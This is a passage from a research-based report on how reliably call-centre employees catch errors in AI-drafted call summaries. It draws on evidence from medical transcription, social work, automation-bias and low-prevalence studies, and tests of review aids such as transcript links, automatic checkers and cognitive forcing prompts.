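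An error counted as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's future care, directly or through billing or a legal case.

| Version of the note | All errors | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the software | 8,161 | 468 | 138 of 217 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 41 | 32 (14.7%) |
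| After the doctor signed | 328 | 21 | 17 (7.8%) |

The doctors' review reduced clinically significant errors by 49%, from 41 to 21, but errors of all kinds by only 29%. If some doctors also introduced new errors, the doctors must have caught slightly more than these figures show.

The doctors' review reduced some kinds of errors more than others. Errors about medication fell from 15 to 6, but errors about physical examinations stayed at 15, and errors in numbers fell only from 12 to 10. These counts are small, but they give reason to doubt that reviewers will reliably notice a wrong amount or date in a summary.

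In one note, the doctor prescribed oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back, so the signed note read as an instruction to take the drug regularly. The sentence was still fluent and medically plausible, so a reader couldn't tell from it that words were missing.

Later authors sometimes credit doctors with more of the improvement than they achieved. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking for dentists and other clinicians, cite the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% of notes in a passage on clinicians' editing. But transcriptionists achieved most of that fall, bringing the figure down to 14.7% before the doctors saw the text. The doctors then reduced it to 7.8%. A call centre has no transcriptionist between the software and the employee,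 so it shouldn't expect the whole improvement from one quick check.

The errors left for the doctors were harder to find, because the transcriptionists had already removed the obvious ones. Some of the speech-recognition errors were nonsense that almost anyone would question, such as "driving an Academy" for "driving a Camry". A language model is more likely to turn a mistake into a sensible sentence, so the errors in a call summary may be more like the ones the transcriptionists missed than the ones they fixed.

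Call-centre employees have a clear advantage over these doctors if they check a draft straight after the call, when they will probably remember much more of it. The median doctor signed the note about 23 hours after the transcriptionist returned it, and one took 146 days. But the doctors had dictated the notes themselves, so they were checking their own words, while an employee has to judge whether an AI's account of a conversation is fair and complete.

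Two of the researchers independently checked a sample of 33 notes, and each missed about 22% of the errors the other had found. Their only task was to find errors, and they had a full transcription to check against, so it is unrealistic to expect an employee to catch nearly all errors between calls.

### What social workers reported

Social workers use AI to write up conversations about people's families, health and safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied this in *Scribe and Prejudice*. The institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to a summary by CASCAIDr (2026), a social-care advice organisation.

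According to CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), some errors had reached official files, including false warnings that a person had thoughts of suicide. Such a warning could change how every later reader treats that person. The social worker who held the conversation seems well placed to catch this kind of fabrication, which suggests that having been there isn't enough if the check is hurried or doesn't happen.

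The institute found that social workers took full responsibility for what the tools produced. But the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, which quotes the findings, adds that social workers differed significantly in how accurate they thought the tools were and in what they understood "human in the loop" to mean. One person may take it to mean comparing each statement with their own notes, while another may think a quick read is enough. Employers that tell staff only to "review" a draft leave the same room for interpretation.

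Many social workers also lacked preparation for the job. Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026) reports a lack of training and guidance, inconsistent safeguards and a "great risk" of inaccurate information entering care records. The institute still saw benefits. Parker, who works there, argues in *Scribe and prejudice* (2026) that the tools could give social workers considerably more time with the people they support.

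Interviews can't show what share of errors social workers catch, because social workers can't report errors they didn't notice. The interviews also can't show how common the false warnings are. They are more useful as evidence about working conditions. Social workers are trained professionals who accept responsibility for records that can affect whether a child stays at home, yet they don't agree on how to check a draft. Call-centre staff are unlikely to agree either without clearer instructions.

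Social workers' conversations are also longer and harder to summarise than a call about a bill. A social worker has to decide whether a parent's hesitation matters, while Mr Hale's reviewer needs to check a date, a condition and a request for a text message. Call summaries should therefore be easier to check, at least when the customer's problem is simple.

### Would call-centre staff do better or worse?

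The medical and social-care findings don't all point in the same direction for call centres.

| How the call-centre check differs | Likely effect on the catch rate |
|---|---|
| The employee has just heard the conversation | Higher |
| Most facts are names, dates, amounts and promises, which need no diagnosis | Higher |
| The draft may be only a few sentences long | Higher |
| The employee may have only seconds to check it | Lower |
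| The employee has less training, and the possible harm is less obvious | Lower |
| One call follows another, so details may run together | Lower |
| The employee may have taken no notes during the call | Lower |

Call staff's biggest advantage is probably that they review the summary while the call is fresh in their memory. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation had never spoken to the patients, and doctors who signed dictated notes often did so a day later. An employee who promised Ms Reid a callback a minute ago has a good chance of noticing if the draft records a refund instead.

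An employee's memory of the call only helps if they read the draft. NiCE lets administrators set the length of its summaries at between 40 and 250 words. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, reading one takes between 10 seconds and just over a minute, before any corrections. O'Kane and colleagues cite simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI draft. Clinical notes are more complicated than most call notes, so staff don't need that long for a call about a broadband bill. But if a company expects the whole check to take ten seconds, employees can't finish reading the longer summaries, and their memory of the call will do little to catch errors in them.

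The effects of training and stakes are harder to judge. Doctors have more specialist knowledge than call-centre staff need, and they know that a wrong dose can kill. But most of the doctors in the simulation still missed the errors, and 20 hours of AI training didn't protect those in Qazi and colleagues' trial from faulty advice.

The type of fault matters too. O'Kane and colleagues suggest that omissions may be particularly hard to find, because the reviewer has to recognise what isn't there. Airbnb's annotators, however, found 21 of 39 omissions and 10 of 22 notes with something untrue. They had specific questions to answer about the customer's issue and the employee's promises, which may have made omissions easier to notice. An employee without such questions who is already thinking about the next caller could easily forget that Ms Reid had lost her job.

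If 6% to 13% of a call centre's drafts contained a fault that matters, as at Airbnb, and staff caught a third to a half of those drafts, roughly 300 to 870 of every 10,000 saved summaries would still be faulty. If staff caught 80% because the call was fresh in their memory, about 120 to 260 would be faulty. If they had so little time that they caught only 10%, about 540 to 1,170 would be faulty.

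## Why do reviewers miss errors?

Reviewers may miss an error because they trust the software, because errors are so rare that they stop expecting them, or because the error is an omission. Reading the draft may also change what they remember of the call, and they may have no time to check their memory against the transcript. Nearly all the experiments on these causes took place outside call centres, with doctors, airport screeners, students or online volunteers.

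### Trusting a system that is usually right

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output instead of checking it. It is closely related to complacency, which means watching a system less carefully because it has been reliable so far. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey's review of experiments, explains both largely as problems of attention. People become complacent when their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

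After a call, an employee may have to issue a credit, send an email, choose a wrap-up code and check the AI-written summary. Checking the summary is the only one of these tasks that already looks done. A customer who doesn't receive a credit will soon call back, but skipping the check will probably have no effect that day. An employee can therefore stop checking even if they don't think the software is always right.

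Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. People follow a system's advice despite contrary evidence, or they fail to act because the system didn't alert them. Ms Reid's reviewer would make the first mistake by saving the draft with £50 in it, even though they remember "fifteen". They would make the second by forgetting her job loss because the draft didn't mention it.

Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that experts are also prone to complacency and automation bias, that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Their review predates today's language models, so it doesn't cover how people respond to a fluent paragraph about a conversation they have just had. The newer trial with AI-trained doctors is consistent with their conclusions, since those who received some faulty ChatGPT advice scored 14 points lower. Experience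 may still reduce automation bias, though. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, when the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced.

Fluent text may make the problem worse. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* quotes the consultant Leigh Coney, who argues that experts judge work quickly by its pattern and accept it without looking closer if the structure, conclusions and tone are what they expect. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it fits call summaries well, because a model can report a refund that nobody agreed to in the same tidy format it uses for accurate summaries.

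In a survey reported by American Banker, 34% of 230 US bank professionals chose automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safety framework, ahead of misaligned incentives at 27%. The survey measured concern, not how often reviewers miss errors. The two answers also overlap, because an employee whose manager rewards speed has a good reason to accept the draft whether or not they trust the software.

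Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the causes of such mistakes are often more complicated than "complacency", even when that seems the natural explanation. How people use a machine's help depends on the case, their skills and the design of the system. A call-centre manager who blames complacency will probably send another reminder to be careful, which won't help an employee who read the draft attentively but had forgotten what the customer said.

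The little evidence from call centres shows that staff don't always defer to AI. Fisher (2025), in *Contact Center AI Assistants Are Introducing New Inefficiencies & Burdens, Finds Study*, describes how employees at the Guangxi power company largely ignored a feature meant to recognise customers' emotions. It relied too much on volume and often classed ordinary loud speech as negative. Employees could hear the customer, so they judged the mood themselves. A summary tool that makes a serious mistake in one draft out of ten gives staff far less reason to be suspicious. Nobody appears to have tested whether call-centre reviewers accept wrong statements that they would have rejected without the draft.

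### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) demonstrated the effect in a laboratory study motivated by searches for knives in luggage and tumours in mammograms. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

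The effect also occurs in real work. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a test by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of cancers when the images appeared in the clinic, where cancer is rare, but only 12% when the same images appeared in a set where cancer was common. The difficulty of the cases therefore can't explain the gap. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* adds that airport screeners are susceptible too, and that drivers notice fewer hazards when hazards are rare.

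Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no decisions, separates two possible reasons for this. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is how well a person can tell a faulty item from a sound one. The criterion, *c*, is how much evidence they need before they say that something is wrong. In the simplest version of the theory:

Share of faulty items flagged = Φ(*d′*/2 − *c*)

Share of sound items flagged = Φ(−*d′*/2 − *c*)

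Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a score into a proportion. A hypothetical reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 and a neutral criterion of 0 flags 84% of faulty drafts and 16% of sound ones. If their criterion rises to 0.75, they flag 60% of faulty drafts and 4% of sound ones. They now miss 40% of faulty drafts instead of 16%, although their ability to tell faulty drafts from sound ones hasn't changed.

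*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that when targets were rare, people became much readier to say that nothing was there, a shift in criterion that averaged 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). The difference in sensitivity, the ability to tell whether a target is present, was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

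The true shift may be smaller than Caruso and colleagues' average. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when researchers publish mainly striking results. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects came with enough data to include. The shift was also larger in laboratory tasks where people learned after every decision whether they had been right, and in some tasks it disappears without feedback. Most call-centre staff never find out which of the drafts they saved were faulty, so the average probably overstates the effect on them.

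Faults in call summaries may not be rare enough to cause the full low-prevalence effect. Between 6% and 13% of Airbnb's notes had a fault that mattered, while most of the low-prevalence conditions in the meta-analysis had targets in 2% to 5% of cases. The shift grew with the gap between the two prevalence levels in each comparison, so a call centre like Airbnb's would probably see a milder effect than an airport does.

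Each kind of fault is rarer than faults in general. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a mobile game about airport screening in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An employee who corrects clumsy wording every day may stay alert to it but not expect a summary to include a request that the customer never made.

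This suggests that better software could make reviewers worse at reviewing. At the invented broadband company, 20% of drafts are faulty, reviewers fix 40% of those, and 12% of saved summaries stay faulty. Suppose a new model reduces faulty drafts to 15%, but reviewers find so little to correct that their catch rate falls to 20%. Then 12% of saved summaries would still be faulty (0.15 × 0.80). If the new model reduced faulty drafts to 10%, the records would improve even if reviewers corrected nothing. A company would have to measure the catch rate again after changing models to know whether its records had improved.

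People who screen emails for cyberattacks also miss a larger share of attacks when attacks are rare, so the effect extends beyond pictures. No published test appears to have varied the share of faulty call summaries to see whether employees miss more of the faulty ones when they are rare.

### Looking for something that isn't there

People sometimes miss errors that are in plain view. *Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022) puts an overlooked typo in the same class as a driver's failure to see a cyclist at a junction. Omissions are a different problem, because looking harder at the draft can't reveal them. An employee who only checks whether each sentence in Ms Reid's draft is true won't notice that it leaves out her lost job. To notice that, they have to start from the call and ask what the note needs to include.

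Omissions are also common. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. They tested whether a second language model could find such errors by comparing the note with the transcript. They built pairs of notes that were identical except for one error and measured how often the model scored the faulty note lower, with 0.5 expected from guessing. Across eight designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

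Fox and colleagues suggest that models struggle to spot omissions because an open question such as "is anything missing?" gives them no text to examine. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation missed omissions about as often as other errors, so Fox and colleagues think this weakness may be specific to models. O'Kane and colleagues suspected that people share it. The question is still open because the simulation included only four faulty drafts.

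The doctors could also reread the patient's message to check for anything the reply had left out. An employee who checks a call summary from memory won't notice that it omits the lost job if they have forgotten about the job themselves.

An omission may be even harder to find when the summary still mentions part of the missing information. In the sound clinical notes that Fox and colleagues used, 32% of the facts they mapped appeared in more than one place. When they removed the main statement of a fact but left another full mention elsewhere, neither of their two best automatic methods could detect the loss. Something similar could happen with the draft summary of Ms Reid's call if it said "payment discussed". The phrase mentions the topic but leaves out the details, and a hurried reviewer might remember that she had difficulty paying and assume that the next employee would understand this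 too.

### When the draft changes the memory

Having heard the call helps an employee less if the draft changes what they remember of it.

A misleading account can change what witnesses report having seen, which psychologists call the misinformation effect. In the 1970s, Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues showed people slides of a road accident, then asked them a question that mentioned the wrong road sign. Many later picked the wrong sign as the one they had seen. Researchers still argue about whether the new information replaces the memory or people simply rely on the most recent account, but a reviewer misled by a summary would make the same mistake either way.

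Checking a draft puts the employee in a similar position. Ms Reid said her bill was fifteen pounds higher, and a few minutes later the employee reads a draft that gives £50 as fact for the same bill. If they had no firm memory of the amount, £50 may now feel like what she said. The draft would then seem to agree with their memory because it was the source of that memory. The reviewer of Mr Hale's summary is at similar risk, since Mr Hale and the employee did discuss 14 May before settling on 16 May.

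A draft can also shape what the employee thinks the call was about. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and members of the public to weigh risk more heavily in simulated decisions about defendants. People concentrate on whatever the algorithm highlights, often without realising it. A draft about a sports channel and a refund could make Ms Reid's job loss seem like small talk, especially to an employee already thinking about the next caller.

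The effect may be weaker here than in the witness experiments because the employee reads the draft within minutes, took part in the conversation and probably acted on some of the facts. Someone who has just typed 16 May into a booking system is unlikely to accept 14 May in the draft. They are more likely to accept a wrong figure for an amount that the customer mentioned once in passing. No published study appears to have tested whether AI drafts change what call-centre employees remember, so the size of this effect is unknown.

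The change in the employee's memory could outlast the review. If a customer disputes the note six months later and a manager asks the employee what happened, the employee will probably reread the note before answering, so their agreement with it would be poor evidence that it is right.

### How long a full check would take

Suppose a call contains six minutes of talk at 150 words a minute. The transcript has 900 words, and an employee who reads 240 words a minute needs 3.75 minutes to read it. A 120-word summary takes another 30 seconds. At 50 calls a day, reading both takes about three and a half hours.

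| How the employee checks | Time per call | Time per day |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the draft and relies on memory | 30 seconds | 25 minutes |
| Reads the draft and the transcript | 4 minutes 15 seconds | About 3½ hours |
| Reads the draft and plays the recording | 6 minutes 30 seconds | Almost 5½ hours |

These figures exclude correction time and are based on one full reading of the transcript. In practice, an employee might skim most of it and reread the difficult parts.

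Comparing the draft with the full transcript takes far more time than call centres seem to plan for. Before Airbnb introduced its new tool, employees spent 10% of their time writing notes by hand, which would be 36 seconds of a six-minute call. Reading the draft and the transcript would take seven times as long, and more than eight times the 30 seconds that ACC hoped to save on each call. ACC planned to judge its tool by handle time and after-call work, so an employee who opened the transcript every time would make the tool look like a failure.

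American bankers face the same problem on a larger scale. Patrick Hall of George Washington University gave American Banker the example of software that prepares loan documents in three minutes, which a person then spends 11 hours verifying. The company would have done better to prepare the documents itself. Staff who check call summaries from memory are doing what the schedule allows, which is often a sensible use of their time.

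Whether a fuller check is worthwhile depends on how often drafts are wrong and how much is lost when an error goes undetected. In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a full check takes nine lookups of three minutes each, or 27 minutes, and an undetected error wastes ten hours. The full check is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts are faulty (27 ÷ 600 minutes).

The same reasoning gives a rough answer for call summaries. Suppose that 6% to 13% of drafts have a fault that matters, that a check from memory already catches 40% of them, and that reading the transcript would catch all the rest. The extra 3.75 minutes of reading then saves time overall if the average missed fault would take up more than about 48 to 104 minutes of somebody's time. Omitting a detail about a sports channel would take up far less, but omitting a job loss could take up that much if the company later chases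 Ms Reid for a debt and she has to explain everything again. Much of that time would be hers, while the company and its employee would save the 3.75 minutes, so a company that counts only its own time will check too little.

A partial check may catch a good share of the errors. *Counting the Bandages* describes a test of an AI that reviewed company accounts, in which one lookup caught 32% of the faulty drafts, three caught 48% and nine caught all of them. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired or remember a phone call, so we can infer little about employees from these percentages. Still, the first lookup did much better than a random one would have, because the reviewer could guess where the fault was likely to be. No published call-centre study shows how the catch rate changes with the time staff have.

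### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Green, of the University of Michigan, argues that governments require human oversight without evidence that people can provide it. He examined 41 laws, proposed laws, guidelines and other documents on how officials should oversee algorithms. Some restrict decisions made by a machine alone, some leave the final decision to an official, and others require "meaningful" oversight by someone who understands the system and considers all the relevant information.

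In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms", Ben Green argues that none of the three common kinds of oversight rule reliably protects the public. If a rule requires a person to be involved in each decision, an organisation can comply by having someone approve whatever the algorithm produces. Rules that let people override the algorithm often make matters worse, because people tend to override it in the wrong cases. In several American jurisdictions, for example, judges often detained defendants whom a risk score had recommended for release. Rules that require meaningful oversight are supposed to depend on explanations of how the system works, but in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. London police officers who checked matches from a live facial-recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as actually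 were.

His second point is that ineffective human review helps organisations introduce flawed tools that people might not have accepted otherwise. People object to an algorithm because it makes mistakes, the organisation promises that a human will review its output, and the objection loses its force. The mistakes continue, and frontline staff take the blame, as in the cases that Elish describes.

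ACC's privacy assessment rates the risk of inaccurate summaries as low, mainly because staff will review the drafts. The rating may be right, since reviewers who have heard the call could be good at catching errors, but ACC assumed the review would work without knowing what share of errors reviewers catch.

Green opposes letting algorithms make government decisions alone. He proposes that an agency first explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve the plan before the agency goes ahead. If a tool needs frequent correction, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

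Green's evidence fits call summaries only in part. Most of it concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A judge can't look up the answer to that, whereas Ms Reid's reviewer heard her say fifteen. Green also concedes that child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. People can evidently correct a machine in some jobs, and a reviewer who heard the call is more likely than most to be able to. Even so, his demand for evidence is reasonable, because a call centre can find out how many errors its reviewers catch, while a court may wait years to learn whether a prediction was right.

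### Is an imperfect check still worth having?

A check that misses most errors can still be very useful. If the invented broadband company saved 10,000 drafts without review, 2,000 of its records would be faulty. Reviewers who caught 40% of these would correct 800 and leave 1,200. Those 800 corrections are a good reason to keep the review, even though it misses the rest.

This reply assumes that reviewers don't damage sound drafts. If they introduce a fault into some of them, the residual error rate becomes:

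Residual error rate = *p* × (1 − catch rate) + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Review reduces errors as long as *p* × catch rate is greater than (1 − *p*) × *f*, where *p* is the share of drafts that are faulty before review and *f* is the share of sound drafts that reviewers spoil. If 20% of drafts are faulty and reviewers catch 40% of those, review stops reducing errors once they spoil 10% of the sound drafts. If only 6% are faulty, spoiling about 2.6% is enough to cancel the benefit at the same catch rate, so leaving sound drafts alone matters more as the drafts improve.

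In the study of dictated medical notes, serious errors fell from 41 to 21 after the doctors' review, so the review clearly did more good than harm. Green's judges seem to have done more harm than good. Call-centre employees who correct facts they remember are probably more like the doctors, but nobody has published what share of good summaries they make worse.

The calculation is a better response to Green's first point than to his second. Review makes a given tool safer, but a company may also adopt a worse tool because it expects staff to check the output. If managers would have rejected software with a 20% fault rate without that check, the fair comparison is between their current 12% fault rate and the rate they had before adopting the software.

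### Were handwritten notes any better?

Before AI, call-centre records depended on what a busy employee remembered and had time to type. The best comparison from customer service is Airbnb's, in which uncorrected AI notes scored higher than employees' own for both completeness and truthfulness. If the scores are right, even a weak review would leave Airbnb with better records than it had when employees wrote their own notes.

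Medical notes written by clinicians have many faults too. Fox and colleagues checked 98 such notes from two public research collections against transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one discrepancy that mattered, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Missing facts accounted for 56% of the discrepancies in the first collection. Clinicians also overstated the certainty of some statements, such as by turning "i think you've got a little contusion" into a firm diagnosis.

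These figures shouldn't be compared directly with the 31.3% of AI-written notes in which the same researchers had found a verified failure, although they look much worse. The check on the clinicians' notes counted any material fact that the transcript established and the note lacked, including facts that a good short note leaves out on purpose. The figure for AI notes came from a stricter test of what counts as an error. The results still show that notes written by professionals aren't a reliable standard for measuring errors in AI drafts.

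Two sets of notes with the same error rate could also do different amounts of harm. Employees writing from memory are more likely to leave something out than to invent it, and later readers may notice a gap in a short note more easily than a false statement in a detailed one. Employees' mistakes also vary from person to person, but if a language model has trouble with one kind of promise, the same distortion can appear in the notes of all 300 people who use it. An update can also introduce a new fault for everyone at once.

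## What makes review work better, and how can its catch rate be measured?

Checking a draft fully against the call takes several minutes, which few call centres allow. Software can make the comparison quicker, or make the employee think about the call before accepting the draft. A company can also ask the customer or a colleague to help, or allow more time. Most tests of these remedies were done outside call centres, so a company that adopts one should measure its own catch rate before and after.

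### Links from the summary to the transcript

Linked text lets a reviewer point at a statement in the draft and see the part of the transcript it is based on. Pointing at "agreed to refund" in Ms Reid's draft would bring up line 9, where the employee only offers to ask the billing team. This check takes a few seconds, while reading the whole transcript of a six-minute call takes almost four minutes.

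*Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) tested links from summaries of medical notes back to the notes themselves. GPT-4 wrote each summary, split it into claims and matched each claim to a passage in the note. A false claim either had no link or linked to a passage that might contradict it.

Twenty people answered questions about the notes, half of them with the links and half without. When the summary contained a genuine GPT-4 error, they answered 70% of the questions correctly with links (28 of 40) and 12.5% without (5 of 40). They were also faster with links, averaging 1.8 minutes instead of 2.9. When doctors had already verified the summary, the scores were 90% with links and 75% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

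The improvement on faulty summaries is very large for such a simple feature. But the questions pointed participants towards the facts in dispute, and call-centre employees don't get that help. Of the 159 links that doctors checked, 129 were completely correct, 18 slightly changed the meaning and 12 were wrong.

*HoT* (2025) found that similar highlighting can make people miss more errors. In the study, 63 students judged whether a language model's answers to maths and reading problems were right. Some saw coloured highlights that linked facts in the answer to facts in the question, while the others saw the same answers without highlights.

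| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers that students accepted | 84% | 79% |
| Wrong answers that students spotted | 55% | 72% |

According to *HoT*, highlights would still improve people's judgements overall in practice, because most answers are right. But they could leave a call centre worse off. If 60 of 1,000 drafts were faulty and reviewers performed like these students, highlights would raise the share of all drafts judged correctly from 78% to 83%, but would also raise the number of faulty drafts missed from 17 to 27.

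The two results probably differ because the errors were of different kinds. A link can show that a summary contradicts its source, but the facts highlighted in a maths answer may all be right while the reasoning is wrong. Call summaries are more like the medical notes. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) also suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easier than doing the task alone.

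Even so, a link can make a wrong statement look right. If a reviewer pointed at "14 May" in Mr Hale's draft, the software would show the line where the employee offers that date, not the later booking for 16 May. *VArify* (2026) cites a similar problem among experts in knowledge graphs (diagrams of connected facts), who sometimes trusted wrong answers too much when a helpful-looking diagram came with them. Software for call summaries could reduce this risk by showing the lines around each linked passage, along with every other date or amount in the call.

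If Ms Reid said fifteen but the transcript has £50, a reviewer can't catch the error by following a link to the transcript, so they also need to be able to play that part of the recording. To find omissions, reviewers need links from the transcript to the summary. In Kambhamettu and colleagues' software, readers could hold down a key to highlight every passage that the summary covered. In Ms Reid's transcript, the line about her lost job would stay unhighlighted, but so would much of the small talk. The study didn't measure whether this feature helped people find omissions.

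### Automatic checkers

NatWest's checker, DreamCatcher, compares 18 types of detail in each summary, such as names, dates and amounts of money, with the transcript. If a detail doesn't match, the software finds the transcript passages closest in meaning to the sentence containing it, and another model estimates whether those passages support the sentence. Gupta and colleagues report that the checker misclassified one of 76 labelled items.

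That result is promising, but only six or seven of the items were faulty. A checker that catches two-thirds of faults on average would have about a 9% chance of catching six out of six.

Comparing details also misses some important errors. Mr Hale's 14 May and Ms Reid's £50 both appear in the transcripts, so both would match. The sentence about paperless bills contains no name, date or amount, so the first step might not flag it. Ms Reid's lost job isn't in the draft, so there is no detail to compare with the transcript.

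Checkers that use a language model to judge meaning should handle some of these cases better, though Airbnb's automatic judge missed about a third of the faults an expert found. In *Factored Verification*, George and Stuhlmüller (2023) tested an older checker on a benchmark of summaries and found it was right 76.2% of the time. When they had models rewrite their own summaries of academic papers after automatic criticism, GPT-4's average fell from 0.84 to 0.46 invented statements per summary. Newer models may do better at both tasks. A call centre could use a checker in the same way to correct a draft before the employee sees it.

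Many companies will prefer to show the employee a warning. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested this with people who used a language model to search for information. Participants relied too much on the model when it was wrong, but colour-coded highlighting helped them spot errors and make more accurate decisions.

The danger is that employees stop reading whatever the software hasn't flagged. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people using older automated systems in aviation and monitoring tasks tend to overlook problems that the systems fail to flag. It is uncertain how strongly this applies to call summaries, where employees have their own memory of the conversation.

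In an invented example, 60 drafts in a batch are faulty. Without flags, reviewers fix 24 of them (40%). With flags, they fix 90% of the faulty drafts that the checker flags.

| Faulty drafts that the checker flags | Total fixed if reviewers still catch 40% of the others | Total fixed if reviewers ignore the others |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 60 | 44 | 36 |
| 20 of 60 | 34 | 18 |

The better checker helps even if reviewers read only what it flags. The weaker one could be worse than having no checker, because reviewers would fix 18 faulty drafts instead of 24. A company can find out which situation it is in only if its test includes errors that the software doesn't flag. The experiment in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* included such errors. It highlighted likely errors in AI-written text but deliberately left some others unhighlighted.

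### Making people think before they accept AI advice

Another approach is to interrupt people before they can accept the AI's suggestion. Researchers call such interruptions cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them in an experiment with 199 people in the United States.

Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then choose a replacement with less carbohydrate but a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested an answer and identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately with an explanation, and others had no AI help. The forcing designs made people wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, click a button to see it, or give their own answer first.

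| Share who identified the right ingredient | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design were more than three times as likely to be right as people who saw the suggestion immediately. But they still did much worse than people with no AI, so the designs removed only part of the harm. Across all the meals, the designs made almost no difference, and none of the three designs was clearly better than the others.

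Participants found the forcing designs more complex. People who liked and trusted the system most tended to do worst when it was wrong, so a call centre shouldn't choose a review screen just because staff prefer it. On the full task of choosing both ingredients, the benefit of the forcing designs was clear only among people who enjoy demanding mental work. They gave the best answer to 11% of the questions with faulty advice, up from 2%, while other people improved only from 3% to 6%.

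Later papers are less encouraging about forcing designs. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), which reviews earlier work, concludes that these designs reduce over-reliance on AI but do not improve appropriate reliance, in which people accept good advice and reject bad advice. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing made automation bias worse.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared three remedies among 400 people who answered each question alone and then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was wrong half the time. The questions were logic problems from a law-school admission test and estimates of quantities. One remedy highlighted words the model was less certain about, and another left out the final answer so that people had to work it out. On the logic problems, both made people better at rejecting wrong advice, but neither significantly improved appropriate reliance.

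The remedy that improved appropriate reliance was a plain reminder to verify the information, though it made no significant difference on the estimation task. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* also warns that people may learn to ignore a repeated message, and a call-centre employee might see this one 50 times a day.

Two studies tested writing tasks, which are closer to reviewing a summary. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people wrote text from source material with AI help, and some first had to read, highlight or write something themselves. These steps didn't reliably stop the AI's false statements from making the finished text worse. People often kept their own correct answer and added the AI's text to it, even when the two conflicted. A reviewer who did this with Ms Reid's draft would save a note containing both £15 and £50.

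Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people AI-written drafts and the plans behind them, with errors planted in three of the five drafts. Some people had to identify the assumptions in the plan, some had to consider what would happen if an important step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither. Those who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but the difference was significant only in comparison with the group that considered changes. None of the three groups given a task did significantly better than the control group.

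A further analysis by Ghosh and colleagues, which adjusts for differences between participants, reverses the raw accuracy ranking of the four groups. It also shows people doing better on faulty drafts than on sound ones, the opposite of the raw results. The researchers may have coded the outcome backwards, so it would be unwise to rely on either ranking.

### Confirming amounts, dates and promises

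A call centre doesn't need to interrupt the whole review. It could ask the employee to confirm just the details that would do most harm if they were wrong. Before showing the draft, the software could ask four short questions:

1. What amounts did you discuss?
2. What dates did you agree?
3. What did you promise?
4. Did the customer agree to or refuse anything?

The employee answers from memory, and the software highlights any difference between the answers and the draft. Ms Reid's reviewer would enter £15, a decision from the billing team by Friday and a note about her lost job. That would expose three of the four faults in the draft. The reviewer might still miss the invented request for paperless bills.

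The order matters because reading the draft first can change what the employee remembers. A screen that already shows £50 with a box to tick would be easier to use, but employees would be confirming the AI's figure instead of recalling the amount themselves.

Companies should include consent on the list as well as numbers. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues point out that a short reply such as "I don't consent" can be legally important but can easily be left out of a summary. Callback and case numbers also belong on the list, because the next employee may be unable to act without them.

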